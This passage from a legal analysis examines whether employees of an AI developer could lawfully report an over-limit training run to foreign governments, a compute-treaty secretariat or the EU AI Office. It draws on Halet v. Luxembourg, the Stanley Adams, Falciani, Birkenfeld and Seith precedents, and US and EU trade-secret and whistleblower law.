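The European Court of Human Rights refined that approach in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PwC, which obtained favourable tax rulings for multinational companies. Another employee, Antoine Deltour, had already copied about 45,000 pages of confidential documents and given them to a journalist. After the first revelations, Halet contacted the same journalist and, in late 2012, gave him 14 tax returns and two covering letters, which later became part of the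 leak known as LuxLeaks.

PwC dismissed Halet, and a Luxembourg court convicted him of offences including theft and breach of professional secrecy. The appeal court fined him €1,000. It accepted that he had acted in good faith and that the documents were genuine, but thought they added too little to the public debate to outweigh the harm to PwC. A seven-judge chamber of the European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2021. In February 2023 the court's 17-judge Grand Chamber reversed that decision by 12 votes to five. It held that the conviction violated Article 10 and ordered Luxembourg to pay Halet €15,000 in damages and €40,000 towards his costs.

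The Grand Chamber kept the six criteria from *Guja*:

1. whether the person had other channels for the disclosure
2. whether the information was authentic
3. whether the person acted in good faith
4. how strong the public interest in the information was
5. how much harm the disclosure caused
6. how severe the penalty was

The court examines each criterion, ranking none above the others, and then decides whether the penalty was proportionate overall, which makes the result hard to predict. Four of the dissenting judges complained that the majority had left whistleblowers and prosecutors with difficult choices and uncertain outcomes. Verfassungsblog's *New Wine in Old Bottles* (2023) criticised the judgment for still doing too little for whistleblowers.

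The Whistleblower Directive avoids much of this uncertainty. As Abazi and colleagues point out, it does not require a court to weigh the harm to the employer. It also disregards the whistleblower's motive, which remains important at the European Court of Human Rights. But the Directive protects only disclosures made through a fixed list of channels, whereas the Court's criteria do not exclude any recipient in advance.

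### The six criteria applied to a foreign recipient

The Dublin colleague should find it easiest to show that the information is authentic and that the public has an interest in it. Justifying the harm caused and the choice of channel is much harder.

*Authenticity.* The colleague has original records from the company's systems. The court requires whistleblowers to check their information as far as circumstances permit, but does not withdraw protection just because a careful person turns out to be wrong. The colleague should therefore confirm that the 50,000 chips were used for one run, not several.

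In *Halet*, the court stated that information may be of public interest at an international level, or "for other States and their citizens". It gave weight to the interests of states that might have lost tax revenue because of arrangements in Luxembourg. A state that has limited its own developers' training runs has a similar interest in learning that a foreign developer has exceeded the limit.

The strength of that interest depends on what the company did. The court gives most weight to information about unlawful acts, less to information about conduct that is legal but reprehensible, and least to information about matters that cause public controversy. If the treaty limit bound only states, the run would fall into one of the two weaker categories. The dissenting judges objected that almost anything could fit into the weakest category.

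A company could also argue that a secret report gives the public no information. Özen (2025), in *Public Interest as a Parameter for Whistleblowing*, distinguishes the public's interest in enforcing the law from its interest in receiving information, and notes that the court's freedom-of-expression cases mainly concern the second. But in *Halet* the court also said that whistleblowing aims to bring about change, including by prompting public authorities to act. A report to a secretariat that can investigate serves that purpose directly. It would not matter if the secretariat already suspected a breach, because the court accepted that people sometimes have to raise the alarm more than once.

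*Severity of the penalty.* The court held that even a €1,000 fine was disproportionate, partly because Halet had also lost his job and because convictions deter other whistleblowers. A prison sentence for giving three figures to a treaty secretariat would be very hard to defend. The colleague would have a weaker complaint about a civil order to stop further disclosures, particularly if the company sought no damages.

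To assess good faith, the court considers whether the whistleblower wanted money or had a grievance, and also whom they chose to tell. In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), a case about staff shortages in a care home, the court counted it in the employee's favour that she had not gone straight to the media. A confidential report to a treaty body's secretariat is better evidence of good faith than a leak to a newspaper. A report to a foreign ministry invites more suspicion, especially if the whistleblower had applied for a job or residence permit in that country.

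*Harm.* Before *Halet*, the court weighed the public interest against the harm to the employer. It now considers all the harm the disclosure causes, including harm to other private parties and to public interests. The Luxembourg courts had counted only the harm to PwC. The Grand Chamber added the interests of PwC's clients, the public interest in preventing theft and the value of professional secrecy, but still found that the public interest in the disclosure outweighed the harm.

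This comparison partly favours the colleague, who obtained the records in the ordinary course of their work and whose duty of secrecy comes from a contract instead of a law regulating a profession. The company would also need more than a general claim of damage. In *Halet*, the court noted that no lasting harm to PwC seemed to have been established, and press reports suggested that the firm had grown after one difficult year.

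But a foreign disclosure can cause harm that did not arise in *Halet*. A government with its own AI industry might pass the records to a competing developer, or use them in a dispute with Ireland or the United States. A court in Dublin could not make that government return the records. The risk would be much smaller if the colleague gave only the three figures and the extract to a secretariat whose rules required it to keep them secret.

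The court expects employees to go first to a superior or "other competent authority or body", and to the public only as a last resort. "Competent" has a broader meaning here than in the Whistleblower Directive. A secretariat responsible for checking compliance with the limit could reasonably qualify, while a foreign ministry with no power over the developer probably could not.

The colleague may bypass internal channels if they are ineffective, if using them would probably lead to retaliation, or if the information concerns the essence of the employer's business. In *Halet*, the court accepted direct external reporting because PwC's tax work was lawful and a normal part of its business, so an internal complaint was unlikely to stop it. An employee could make the same argument about a large training run that breaks no domestic law. The argument is weaker if the run is illegal, because a manager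 or national regulator could act on the complaint.

The AI Office's reporting tool makes this criterion harder to meet. If the AI Act covers the alleged breach, the company can ask why the colleague sent the records outside the EU when a confidential European channel with investigative powers was available. The colleague would need a specific answer, for example that the AI Office had received the report and done nothing, or that the run breached only the treaty and the AI Office had no power to deal with it.

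## Employees who gave business secrets to foreign or supranational authorities

The closest precedent for the running case also involved the European Commission, which now accepts anonymous reports about AI models. In 1973 Stanley Adams gave the Commission documents from the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, and Switzerland convicted him for doing so. Hervé Falciani, Bradley Birkenfeld and Eckart Seith later gave records or information from Swiss banks to French, American and German authorities. In all four cases, Switzerland was the home state, whose secrecy law protected the information.

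### Stanley Adams and Hoffmann-La Roche

Adams, a Maltese citizen, was a manager at Roche's headquarters in Basle. He copied internal documents showing that Roche rewarded large customers for buying all or most of their vitamins from it. He gave the copies to the Commission, which enforced competition law in the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU. He asked the Commission not to reveal his name. Later that year he left Roche and moved to Italy.

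Switzerland did not belong to the EEC, but under their 1972 trade agreement, a company's abuse of a dominant market position was incompatible with the agreement's proper functioning if it affected trade between the two sides. Swiss prosecutors nevertheless charged Adams with breaching business secrecy and with economic espionage under Article 273, the Swiss offence of passing business secrets to foreign recipients. According to the European Parliament's *Motion for a resolution on the Adams case*, the Basle Court of Appeal sentenced him in September 1977 to a suspended year in prison and the loss of a 25,000-franc surety. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court rejected his last appeal in 1978.

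The Commission used the documents in its case against Roche, which it fined in June 1976. The European Court of Justice largely upheld that decision in 1979. But in late 1974, Commission officials had given staff at Roche subsidiaries copies of some of the documents, edited to hide their source, and from these Roche worked out that Adams had supplied them. A lawyer for Roche then told the Commission that the company was considering a criminal complaint against the informant, but the Commission did not warn Adams.

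Swiss police arrested him on 31 December 1974 as he crossed the border from Italy. They also questioned his wife, who killed herself in January while he was in custody. He left prison on bail in March 1975.

According to Hansard (1984), the record of the British Parliament, the Commission paid Adams £25,000 in May 1980 without admitting liability. Adams later sued the Commission for damages. In *Adams v Commission* (Case 145/83), the European Court of Justice (1985) held that an institution that accepts information from someone who asks for anonymity must respect that condition. The court rejected the Commission's argument that its duty had ended when Adams left Roche. It also held that the Commission should have done everything it could to warn him once it knew that Roche might go to the police.

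The court nevertheless made Adams bear half of his loss. He had not told the Commission that the documents could identify him, had not asked how it would use them, and had returned to Switzerland without checking whether it was safe. *The price of whistle blowing* (2012) describes *Adams* as one of the first damages suits against the EEC and calls the decision flawed. The equal split seems harsh because, although Adams was better placed to know which documents pointed to him, only the Commission knew that Roche had found out about an informant and was considering prosecution.

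The judgment gave the parties nine months to agree on the amount of damages. A British minister told Parliament that in June 1986 the Commission was still studying the details of his claim (Hansard 1986).

### Hervé Falciani and HSBC

Falciani, a French citizen, worked in information technology at HSBC's private bank in Geneva. He downloaded details of 130,000 accounts, according to The Independent's *Hervé Falciani*. He gave data to the French tax authorities after leaving Switzerland in 2008. Swiss prosecutors alleged that he had first tried to sell it in Lebanon, which he denied.

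Prosecutors charged him with illegally obtaining data, economic espionage, and breaches of business and bank secrecy. In November 2015 the Federal Criminal Court convicted him in his absence of aggravated economic espionage but acquitted him of the other charges. The espionage charge involved public and private entities in Lebanon, France, Germany and Britain, according to a wire report carried by Loop PNG. The court sentenced him to five years in prison, minus the 170 days he had spent in detention.

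A lawyer for HSBC told Euronews (2015) that the court had understood that Falciani acted only out of greed. Falciani called it "ridiculous" that the court did not recognise him as a whistleblower, according to Swissinfo's *Falciani lands five-year jail sentence*.

France used the data to pursue tax evaders and shared it with other governments. According to The Independent, authorities recovered about £500 million in unpaid tax. In 2017 HSBC's Swiss private bank agreed to pay France €300 million to settle a criminal investigation.

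Falciani has avoided serving the Swiss sentence because other countries would not hand him over. DW's *'Swissleaks' sentence* (2015) explained that France does not extradite its own citizens. Spanish police arrested him in 2012 and 2018, but Spain's National Court refused extradition both times, partly because Spain had no equivalent offence. The conviction still stands in Switzerland.

### Bradley Birkenfeld and UBS

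Birkenfeld, an American, was a private banker at UBS in Geneva. He learned in 2005 that the bank's advice to clients was illegal and reported it to the UBS compliance office without result, according to The New York Times' *I.R.S. Awards $104 Million to Bradley Birkenfeld, a Whistle-Blower* (2012). In 2007 he told several American authorities, including the Justice Department and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), how UBS helped Americans hide money from tax collectors.

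Swiss law made it a crime to reveal clients' identities, but there appears to be no report of a Swiss conviction. Birkenfeld was convicted in the United States for his own part in the tax evasion. He had helped a billionaire property developer avoid $7.2 million in tax, and in June 2008 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former UBS Banker Sentenced to 40 Months*. He had also withheld details about that client from investigators. He has blamed Swiss secrecy law for this, saying he needed a subpoena before he could name clients.

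Prosecutors asked for 30 months in prison for Birkenfeld, citing his cooperation, but the judge imposed 40 without explaining the increase, according to the ABA Journal's *Ex-UBS Banker Gets 40 Months in Swiss Bank Account Case*. UBS paid $780 million and handed over client names to settle the American case against it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UBS whistleblower*. In September 2012, soon after Birkenfeld left prison, the IRS awarded him $104 million for his information.

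His case is the least similar to a disclosure abroad, because he reported to his own country's government. It is closer to that of an AI employee who helped run the illegal training job. An authority that welcomes the evidence may still prosecute the person who brings it, unless the two agree on immunity first.

### Eckart Seith and the Sarasin documents

Seith, a lawyer in Stuttgart, represented the German businessman Erwin Müller, who had lost millions in a fund sold by the Swiss bank Sarasin. Seith allegedly obtained internal documents with help from two of the bank's employees and passed them to German investigators. The documents concerned cum-ex trades, in which investors claimed refunds of a tax that only one of them had paid. A German court ordered the bank to pay Müller €45 million, according to The Swiss Times' *Zurich public prosecutor’s office examines further appeal in Seith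 case*.

Swiss prosecutors charged Seith and the two employees with economic espionage and breaches of banking law. In April 2019 the Zurich District Court convicted only one employee of espionage, for giving information to a journalist. It convicted Seith and the other employee only of lesser offences under the Banking Act, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Banker Guilty of Corporate Espionage for Leaking Data on Tax Dodge*. Seith received a suspended fine. The verdict did not stand, but it is some evidence that even a Swiss court may hesitate to treat a report to foreign investigators as espionage.

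German authorities used the documents to investigate a fraud that may have cost the treasury up to €12 billion. They did not prosecute Seith for supplying the documents, but they could not end the Swiss case.

The Zurich High Court (Obergericht des Kantons Zürich) overturned the convictions in 2021 because it considered the investigating prosecutor biased. The Federal Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2022. In December 2024 the High Court again found bias and announced that it would discontinue the case, as Swissinfo reported. Its written order, *Beschluss vom 19. Januar 2026*, awarded the two former employees more than 1.7 million francs in total. They had spent 178 and 88 days in pre-trial detention, and both had lost jobs because of the case.

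Prosecutors appealed again, and in July 2026 the Federal Supreme Court sent the case back for a new decision. It held that neither the delays nor the alleged bias justified ending the case, as Revill reported for Reuters. The awards are therefore in doubt, and the three men appear to still have no final verdict more than 12 years after the first arrest.

The defendants had also argued that the prosecutor ignored their right to protection as whistleblowers under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The High Court replied that he could not have known about *Halet v. Luxembourg*, decided years after his investigation, and that their right to protection had not been clear enough for him to drop the case. That answer is incomplete, because the European Court of Human Rights had already protected a whistleblower in *Guja* in 2008. But the High Court was deciding whether the prosecutor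 was biased, so it did not decide whether Article 10 protected the defendants.

### How far the comparison goes

All four cases involve Swiss secrecy law, three involve banks, and none involves AI. Bank records contain private information about clients, while compute records mostly concern the developer. The Swiss offence also depends on where the secret goes, whereas American prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent.

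The known cases are also unrepresentative, because an informant whose identity stays secret and whose employer never sues leaves no court record. Such disclosures end badly less often than these cases suggest. The cases show what can go wrong, but they cannot be used to calculate the risk to an AI employee.

The informants' interests differed too.

| Person | Payment or other interest | Latest known outcome of the criminal case |
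|---|---|---|
| Adams | No payment for the documents | One year, suspended, in Switzerland |
| Falciani | Alleged attempt to sell the data, which he denied | Five years in Switzerland, not served |
| Birkenfeld | $104 million from the IRS | 40 months in the United States, for his part in tax evasion |
| Seith | A client suing the bank | No final verdict in Switzerland |

The two employees in the running case want no money, so they most resemble Adams. His conviction suggests that reporting to a responsible authority without pay can still be a crime if the offence depends on who receives the information. Adams received a lighter sentence than Falciani. Being unpaid may have helped him, but there are many other possible reasons, including how much information each man took.

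Accepting payment can worsen an informant's legal position. According to the law firm CMS (2015), Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court held in February 2015 that an Austrian had committed economic espionage by buying data about German taxpayers from a bank employee and reselling it to German tax authorities for €2.5 million. The court also held that Swiss law applied wherever he had committed the offence. An employee who leaves the country before disclosing secrets may therefore still break the home state's law.

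### Why the trade agreement did not protect Adams

Like the San Francisco employee, Adams could point to a treaty that condemned the kind of conduct he reported. But the Federal Supreme Court did not accept that the treaty's competition rules could justify giving a Swiss company's secrets to the Commission. Those rules committed the two sides to act against certain practices, but did not authorise individuals to report them abroad.

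An American court could reason the same way about a treaty that limited computing power but bound only national governments, especially if Congress had never enacted the limit.

A treaty secretariat would still be a better recipient than the Commission was in 1973. The Commission represented one side of the trade agreement and fined Roche under the EEC's own competition law. The agreement's own institution was a Joint Committee of Switzerland and the EEC. Adams was therefore more like an employee who reports to a foreign government that belongs to the compute treaty. The secretariat in the running case works for all the members, including the United States, and exists to check compliance, so the employee can argue more strongly that the home state has accepted the secretariat's role, although not necessarily this way of supplying it with evidence.

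Adams also brought a separate action, Case 53/84, arguing that the Commission should have taken his case to the Joint Committee, where it could have pressed Switzerland over the prosecution. The European Court of Justice rejected this action on the same day that it decided his claim for damages. Other employees who want governments to take up their prosecution under a treaty would likewise depend on those governments' willingness to do so, unless the treaty gave employees a right to demand it.

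### Protection that stops at the border

France could not cancel Falciani's conviction, although it could decline to extradite him. Adams was safe from arrest until he left Italy for Switzerland. Two of the people accused of supplying the Sarasin documents spent months in Swiss detention, even though German investigators wanted the documents.

An employee in San Francisco would start from a worse position than Falciani because they live in the country most likely to prosecute them. An Irish regulator could welcome the compute records, but American prosecutors would not need Ireland's cooperation to bring a case. The Dublin colleague would be safer from American prosecution while in Ireland, because an Irish court would have to approve extradition. They might have to avoid travelling to the United States for years, which is a serious restriction for someone who works for an American company.

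Falciani's case also shows the limits of an exception that covers only trade-secret law. The court acquitted him of breaching business secrecy but convicted him of economic espionage, a separate offence against the state. The US immunity extends to economic espionage, but Article 5 requires protection only against civil claims, so a member state with a law like Switzerland's could still prosecute an employee who had defeated the company's lawsuit.

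### Exposure by the recipient

Of the four cases, only *Adams* clearly shows a recipient revealing its informant through careless handling. Digital records can expose an informant in the same way. A scheduling extract might contain a username, the time of the export or a label that only one team can see. If the treaty secretariat showed the extract to the developer to ask whether it was genuine, the developer could search its access logs for the person who had exported it, even if the employee's name had been removed from the covering letter.

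The three figures that give the size of the run are safer to show the company than the extract, but even they could identify the employee if few people had access to them. The secretariat could reduce the danger if, instead of presenting what it had received, it asked the company for records of every large run that year. That would take longer, and the company might guess the reason for the request, but the secretariat would not have to reveal any document.

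Under the judgment in *Adams*, an employee who knows that a file can identify them but does not tell the recipient could lose part of any later compensation. This is reasonable if the employee can explain the risk safely, but less so if they send the records anonymously and have no way to receive questions or warnings.

Adams could at least sue the Commission for damages, because the EEC treaty gave the Court of Justice power to hear such claims against Community institutions. If a treaty secretariat exposed an employee, there might be no court that could hear the claim, because treaty bodies are usually immune from national courts. Unless the treaty let individuals bring claims, the employee could bear the whole loss even if the secretariat had been entirely at fault.

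### Effects on the investigation

An unlawful disclosure can also make it harder for the recipient to confirm the evidence. In September 2015 a Swiss court ruled that the government did not have to answer foreign requests for information that were based on stolen data, according to The Wire's *The Swiss Have Sent a Chilling Message to Banking Whistleblowers*. A government accused of breaching a compute treaty could likewise refuse to let the secretariat inspect the data centre because the request relied on stolen logs, even if the logs were accurate. The secretariat would then need evidence that did not depend on the employee, such as satellite images or power records.

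Officials who receive the records may also face prosecution. Swiss federal prosecutors pursued German finance officials over the purchase of CDs of stolen bank data, a practice that had angered the Swiss financial industry since 2010. They closed the case only in 2026, as finews.ch's *Bundesanwaltschaft beendet Verfahren gegen NRW-Finanzbeamte* (2026) reported in July. Inspectors at a treaty body would often have immunity for their official acts, but that immunity would not cover an employee who gave them records.

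## Routes by which the records could reach a foreign or treaty body

The employee in San Francisco and the colleague in Dublin could each send the compute records directly to a foreign government or the treaty secretariat, give them to someone who might pass them on, or describe the breach without revealing any secrets. The choice affects their legal protection and the chance that anyone acts on the evidence.

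### The six routes compared

The table assumes the employee hands over only the three figures that give the size of the run and an extract from the scheduling system. It also assumes Congress has made the treaty limit binding on companies, and that the foreign ministry belongs to a third country outside the EU. The exposure column gives the longest prison term under US trade-secret law. That law can also apply to the Dublin colleague if the records came from American servers.

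| Route | Protection in San Francisco | Protection in Dublin | Maximum exposure | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | No US immunity | Article 5, if the purpose was to protect the public | 15 years | The covering letter proves that a foreign government would benefit |
| Treaty secretariat | No US immunity | Article 5, with better evidence of purpose | 15 years, if the employee knew that member governments would benefit | The treaty does not authorise individuals to report |
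| European AI Office | No US immunity, only confidentiality | Whistleblower Directive, if the run breached the AI Act | 15 years, if the employee knew that a foreign government would benefit | The run breached only the treaty, so the Office cannot act |
| US official | US immunity | Article 5 in Irish courts, US immunity in American ones | None, if the immunity applies | The official does nothing with the records |
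| Lawyer who advises and reports | US immunity, if the lawyer reports only to US officials | Probably Article 5 | None, unless the records go to a recipient the immunity does not cover | The lawyer cannot safely send the records abroad |
| Report without the secrets | No exception needed | No exception needed | None, if the report contains no trade secret | The recipient cannot verify the report |

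The company might also dismiss the employee or sue them for breach of contract, whichever route the employee chooses. Only the Whistleblower Directive deals with both risks.

Sending the records directly is quickest, which matters if the run is still in progress. But in San Francisco, the employee is best protected when someone else decides whether the records leave the country.

### What US officials may pass on

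The US immunity protects an employee who reports to a US official, but the official needs separate legal authority to forward the records to the secretariat.

The main obstacle is the Trade Secrets Act of 1948. This law (section 1905 in the U.S. Code, *Disclosure of confidential information generally*) makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose companies' confidential information "to any extent not authorized by law". Violators face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. According to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, the government must prove that the official knew that the law or agency policy prohibited the disclosure.

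Section 1905 covers a company's "operations" and "style of work" as well as its trade secrets, so an official could not freely send the chip count abroad even if outsiders could have estimated it. The section applies to federal personnel, not to state officials such as California's attorney general, who would have to follow state law.

The words "not authorized by law" permit more disclosure than they first appear to. In an article discussed on the intellectual property blog Written Description (2022), Christopher Morten of Columbia Law School argues that an agency's power to disclose trade secrets depends on the statutes that grant its powers. Several of those statutes do not prohibit disclosure, and some agencies whose own regulations prohibit it might be able to change them. *When Algorithms Meet Regulators*, by the law firm Baker Botts, notes, for example, that statutes allow the Environmental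 Protection Agency to reveal pesticide formulas but restrict the Federal Trade Commission's disclosure of trade secrets. The Department of Commerce's power to forward compute records would therefore depend heavily on how Congress implemented the treaty.

Even if Congress authorized the government to share the records, the company could object that the government was taking its property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected that argument from a company that had voluntarily submitted data for the right to sell a pesticide, knowing that the agency might disclose the data. An AI developer whose employee handed over its records did not submit them voluntarily, so it could argue that *Monsanto* does not defeat its claim.

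Congress has sometimes authorised agencies to send an insider's information abroad. The U.S. Code's *Protection of whistleblowers* (2020) allows the SEC to give foreign securities and law enforcement authorities information that could identify a whistleblower. The SEC does not need the whistleblower's consent, but it must consider the disclosure necessary to protect investors and carry out the purposes of securities law. American recipients must follow the statute's confidentiality rules, while foreign ones need only give the assurances the SEC thinks appropriate.

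This power would rarely help in the running case, because it does not extend to foreign AI regulators or treaty bodies. The law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model. *Confidentiality of information*, a section of that law in the U.S. Code, requires the government to give confidential business information to the convention's Technical Secretariat and other member states, in accordance with the convention. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has a regulation to the same effect.

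Under the chemical weapons law, an official who wilfully makes a prohibited disclosure can go to prison for up to five years, even if they have since left the government. The confidentiality rules also apply to the Secretariat's employees. Before releasing information in the national interest, the government must usually give the company 30 days' notice and a chance to object. That rule does not apply to the transfers to the Secretariat that the convention requires.

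A compute treaty with a similar implementing law would solve much of the problem with section 1905. But the government would have to share only what the treaty required. If the treaty required governments to forward companies' official declarations but did not mention tips from employees, the Department of Commerce might have to send the secretariat a company's false figure but would not have to send the records that disproved it.

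If an employee asks the Department to forward the records, the company could also argue that the disclosure was not in confidence or not "solely" to report or investigate a violation. The employee has a good answer if the secretariat must keep the records secret, because they would remain confidential and the secretariat's inquiry is also an investigation. That answer would be weaker if the covering letter presented the Department as a mere formality before the records went to a foreign government.

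### What European authorities may pass on

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 78*, as adopted in 2024, the Commission and national authorities must protect trade secrets that they obtain in applying the Act. They may share confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries if four conditions are met:

- the exchange is necessary
- it follows the relevant international and trade agreements
- the recipient is a regulatory authority of that country
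- the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality

The AI Office could therefore send compute records to the US Department of Commerce if the Department counted as a regulator and had such an arrangement with the EU. The treaty secretariat is not a regulatory authority of any country, so the Office would need a different legal basis to send it the records. Article 78 preserves the Commission's rights and obligations to exchange information across borders. If the EU had joined the compute treaty and the treaty required its parties to share evidence of breaches, the Office could rely on that obligation.

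The duty to protect trade secrets has an exception for "the cases referred to in Article 5" of the Trade Secrets Directive. An official could argue that this exception allows records revealing misconduct to be shared freely. A court would probably hesitate to accept that argument, because it would let officials avoid the conditions for sharing such records abroad.

An Irish authority that received the report under the European Union's Whistleblower Directive could use the trade secrets only for proper follow-up. Under Article 16(1), it would also need the colleague's explicit consent to give anyone outside its authorised staff information that could reveal who made the report. That could include a scheduling extract that few people had access to. The Directive makes an exception for disclosures that the law requires in national investigations or court proceedings, but a treaty secretariat's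 inquiry is not clearly either of these. The authority might have to ask the colleague first or send only the three figures.

### Reporting to the AI Office from San Francisco

According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), an employee in California can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool but would not have EU protection against retaliation, because that protection covers people whose contracts are governed by EU law. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, advised the Office on the tool's policies.

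The employee would have to rely mainly on confidentiality. AIWI reports that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and that the Office needs the whistleblower's consent before giving identifying information to third parties. This consent requirement is stricter than the SEC's rule. However, of the Office's three reporting channels, only the whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. An employee who used the general complaints form by mistake would have to give their name.

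The Office tells whistleblowers within 14 working days whether it is competent to handle the case, eucrim reports. The San Francisco employee may need that answer before sending any records, because the Office might have no power over a run that breached only the treaty. The employee could ask about this in an initial report without naming the company or giving any figures.

AIWI also suggests that American employees may qualify for the SEC's protection against retaliation, through a separate procedure, if their information shows that the company materially misled shareholders. The U.S. Code offers reinstatement and double back pay to whistleblowers whose employers punish them for lawful acts such as giving information to the SEC. A report to the AI Office in Brussels would not by itself meet that condition, and the company could argue that disclosing its trade secrets there was not lawful.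 The employee would therefore have better protection for a parallel report to the SEC than for the report to the AI Office.

### Using a lawyer

*Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside* (Menell, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) describes lawyers as "conduits" for giving evidence to the government. A lawyer can examine the records, select those that prove the breach, remove usernames and send them to an official without naming the client. The lawyer can also tell the employee whether the run broke US law, which determines whether a later report to an official would be immune.

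The Dublin colleague has a similar option, since getting legal advice should count as a legitimate interest under Article 5. The colleague's solicitor could then report to the AI Office or an Irish authority on the colleague's behalf.

A lawyer is much less useful for sending the records from San Francisco to a treaty secretariat. The employee remains responsible for a disclosure the lawyer makes on their instructions, and the lawyer could face a claim or a conspiracy charge too. American courts refuse to apply attorney–client privilege when a client seeks help to commit a crime. If sending the records would be economic espionage, prosecutors might obtain the conversations in which the employee planned it with the lawyer. Asking whether the disclosure would be legal does not normally forfeit the privilege.

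### When the home government tolerates the breach

Suppose officials at the Department of Commerce already know about the run and have decided to ignore it because they want American developers to stay ahead. The San Francisco employee can still report it to them without trade-secret liability, but the report will achieve nothing. The US immunity covers reports to the government whose compliance is in doubt, but not to the other governments that rely on its promise.

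Menell acknowledged a version of this problem in his 2017 article, where he listed an intermediary who "Is Not Trustworthy" among the limitations of his proposal and treated leaks as a separate issue. A government that tolerates the breach may still keep the company's secret, so the duty of confidentiality that makes officials safe recipients does not make them act. The US immunity does not solve this problem because, unlike the Whistleblower Directive, it sets no deadline after which an employee may take an ignored report elsewhere.

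The government might also control disclosure under the treaty. Under the chemical weapons law, the executive branch decides whether it is in the national interest to disclose confidential business information beyond what the convention requires. Executive Order 13128 gives this decision to the US National Authority, a role held by the State Department, and rules out disclosures contrary to national security or law enforcement needs. Under a similar arrangement for AI, an administration that tolerated the run could use those grounds to withhold the evidence.

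The employee's best response may be to find a different American official. Any federal, state or local official qualifies under the US immunity, and the most natural reading includes members of Congress. An opposition senator or a state attorney general may be more willing to act than the Department of Commerce. The chemical weapons law in the U.S. Code lets a congressional committee's most senior minority member demand information that the government has received under the convention.

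Members of Congress also have unusual freedom to publicise what they learn. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected a senator who had read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The employee would not have that protection. If the employee gave a senator the compute records expecting the senator to read them out, the company could argue that the disclosure was not "in confidence".

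A whistleblower's position is worse if the government takes part in the breach. If a federal agency commissioned the run and could legally exempt it from the limit, there might be no violation of domestic law to report. The records might also be classified, and the immunity does not cover charges under the Espionage Act, which protects national defence information. Thoelecke (2026) explains in *The Public Interest Defense* that motive is irrelevant under the Act, so Edward Snowden could not argue in court that his disclosures about mass surveillance benefited the public. Thoelecke proposes a narrow defence for people who responsibly reveal government wrongdoing, but Congress would have to enact it.

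The Dublin colleague has more options, because neither the Irish authorities nor the AI Office answers to the US government. If the Irish government were tolerating the breach, the colleague could go directly to the AI Office. But if an employee had evidence of only a treaty breach, the law might not protect disclosure to anyone willing and able to investigate.

### Reporting the breach without the secrets

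An employee can avoid much of the legal risk by disclosing less. The statement "one of the company's training runs exceeded the treaty limit" probably reveals no trade secret. If so, the employee doesn't need an exception and can send it to any recipient without breaking trade-secret law.

The nondisclosure agreement may still prohibit the report. The San Francisco employee would have to defend against a contract claim on public policy grounds, while the Dublin colleague could rely on the Whistleblower Directive if they had reported a breach of EU law through a permitted channel.

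The report may also fail to persuade anyone. In a note to his 2016 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Menell cited Harry Markopolos, an outside investigator who told the SEC about Bernard Madoff's suspicious profits. The SEC did not act, and Madoff's fraud eventually caused losses of about $50 billion. Menell thought the fraud would have been far more likely to end sooner if an insider had brought concrete evidence.

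Between an unsupported statement and the full records, the employee could disclose different amounts of evidence:

- **The total only.** This does not reveal how many chips the company used, for how long or how efficiently. But the recipient cannot check the calculation.
- **The chips and dates.** These prove a breach at any utilisation above about 26%, so an expert who was confident that the developer achieved at least 30% would not need the exact figure.
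- **Minimum values.** The employee could report at least 45,000 chips, 85 days and 38% utilisation. These figures still prove a breach:

45,000 × 7,344,000 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.38 ≈ 1.26 × 10²⁶ operations

Minimum values protect the company's secrets only slightly, because a rival would guess that the true figures were not much higher. Leaving out utilisation protects them more, because a rival would not learn how efficiently the company trains its models.

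The number of chips and the dates are also the easiest figures to check without the company's help. If each chip, including its share of the cooling and networking, used 1.4 kilowatts, the run would have needed about 70 megawatts for 90 days. Investigators could compare that with the data centre's electricity records. A match would not prove that all the chips worked on a single run, which is why the scheduling extract is valuable.

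An employee could instead tell the recipient where the evidence is. They might identify the cluster, the dates and the system that holds the scheduling logs, without disclosing what the logs show. This would be most useful to a recipient that can demand documents, such as the AI Office. The treaty secretariat could use the information only if it had inspection powers under the treaty or a member government was willing to help. The location and dates of a run may themselves be confidential, and the company might delete the logs before anyone asked for them.

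Disclosing less can also conflict with an employee's need for protection from prosecution. Someone who helped conduct the illegal run might want a non-prosecution agreement under the San Francisco federal prosecutors' pilot programme. According to WilmerHale, applicants must disclose all the criminal conduct they took part in or know about, and the misconduct must not already be public or known to the Justice Department. An employee who first sent a short report to the secretariat could therefore become ineligible if the secretariat published it or passed it to the Justice Department.

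## Drafting an exception that covers foreign and treaty bodies

To protect an employee's report to the treaty secretariat, lawmakers would have to change the treaty, the national laws that implement it, the US trade-secret statute and the EU's whistleblowing rules. The treaty change would come first because the other changes refer to the treaty.

### Four changes to the law

The treaty should require every member state to let individuals report suspected breaches confidentially to a named body. A limit on compute is not enough by itself, as the Adams case showed. The duty must also cover criminal law, or countries such as Switzerland and China could join the treaty and still punish people for sending business secrets to its secretariat.

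National law then has to make exceeding the limit a "violation of law". The simplest way is a statute that forbids companies to exceed it, but a government could exempt its own contractors. The exception would close that gap if it defined "violation of law" to include any conduct that puts the state in breach of the treaty, whoever ordered it.

In the United States, Congress would add the named body to the recipients listed in section 1833(b). The immunity already covers economic espionage, so an employee who met all its conditions would need no further exception.

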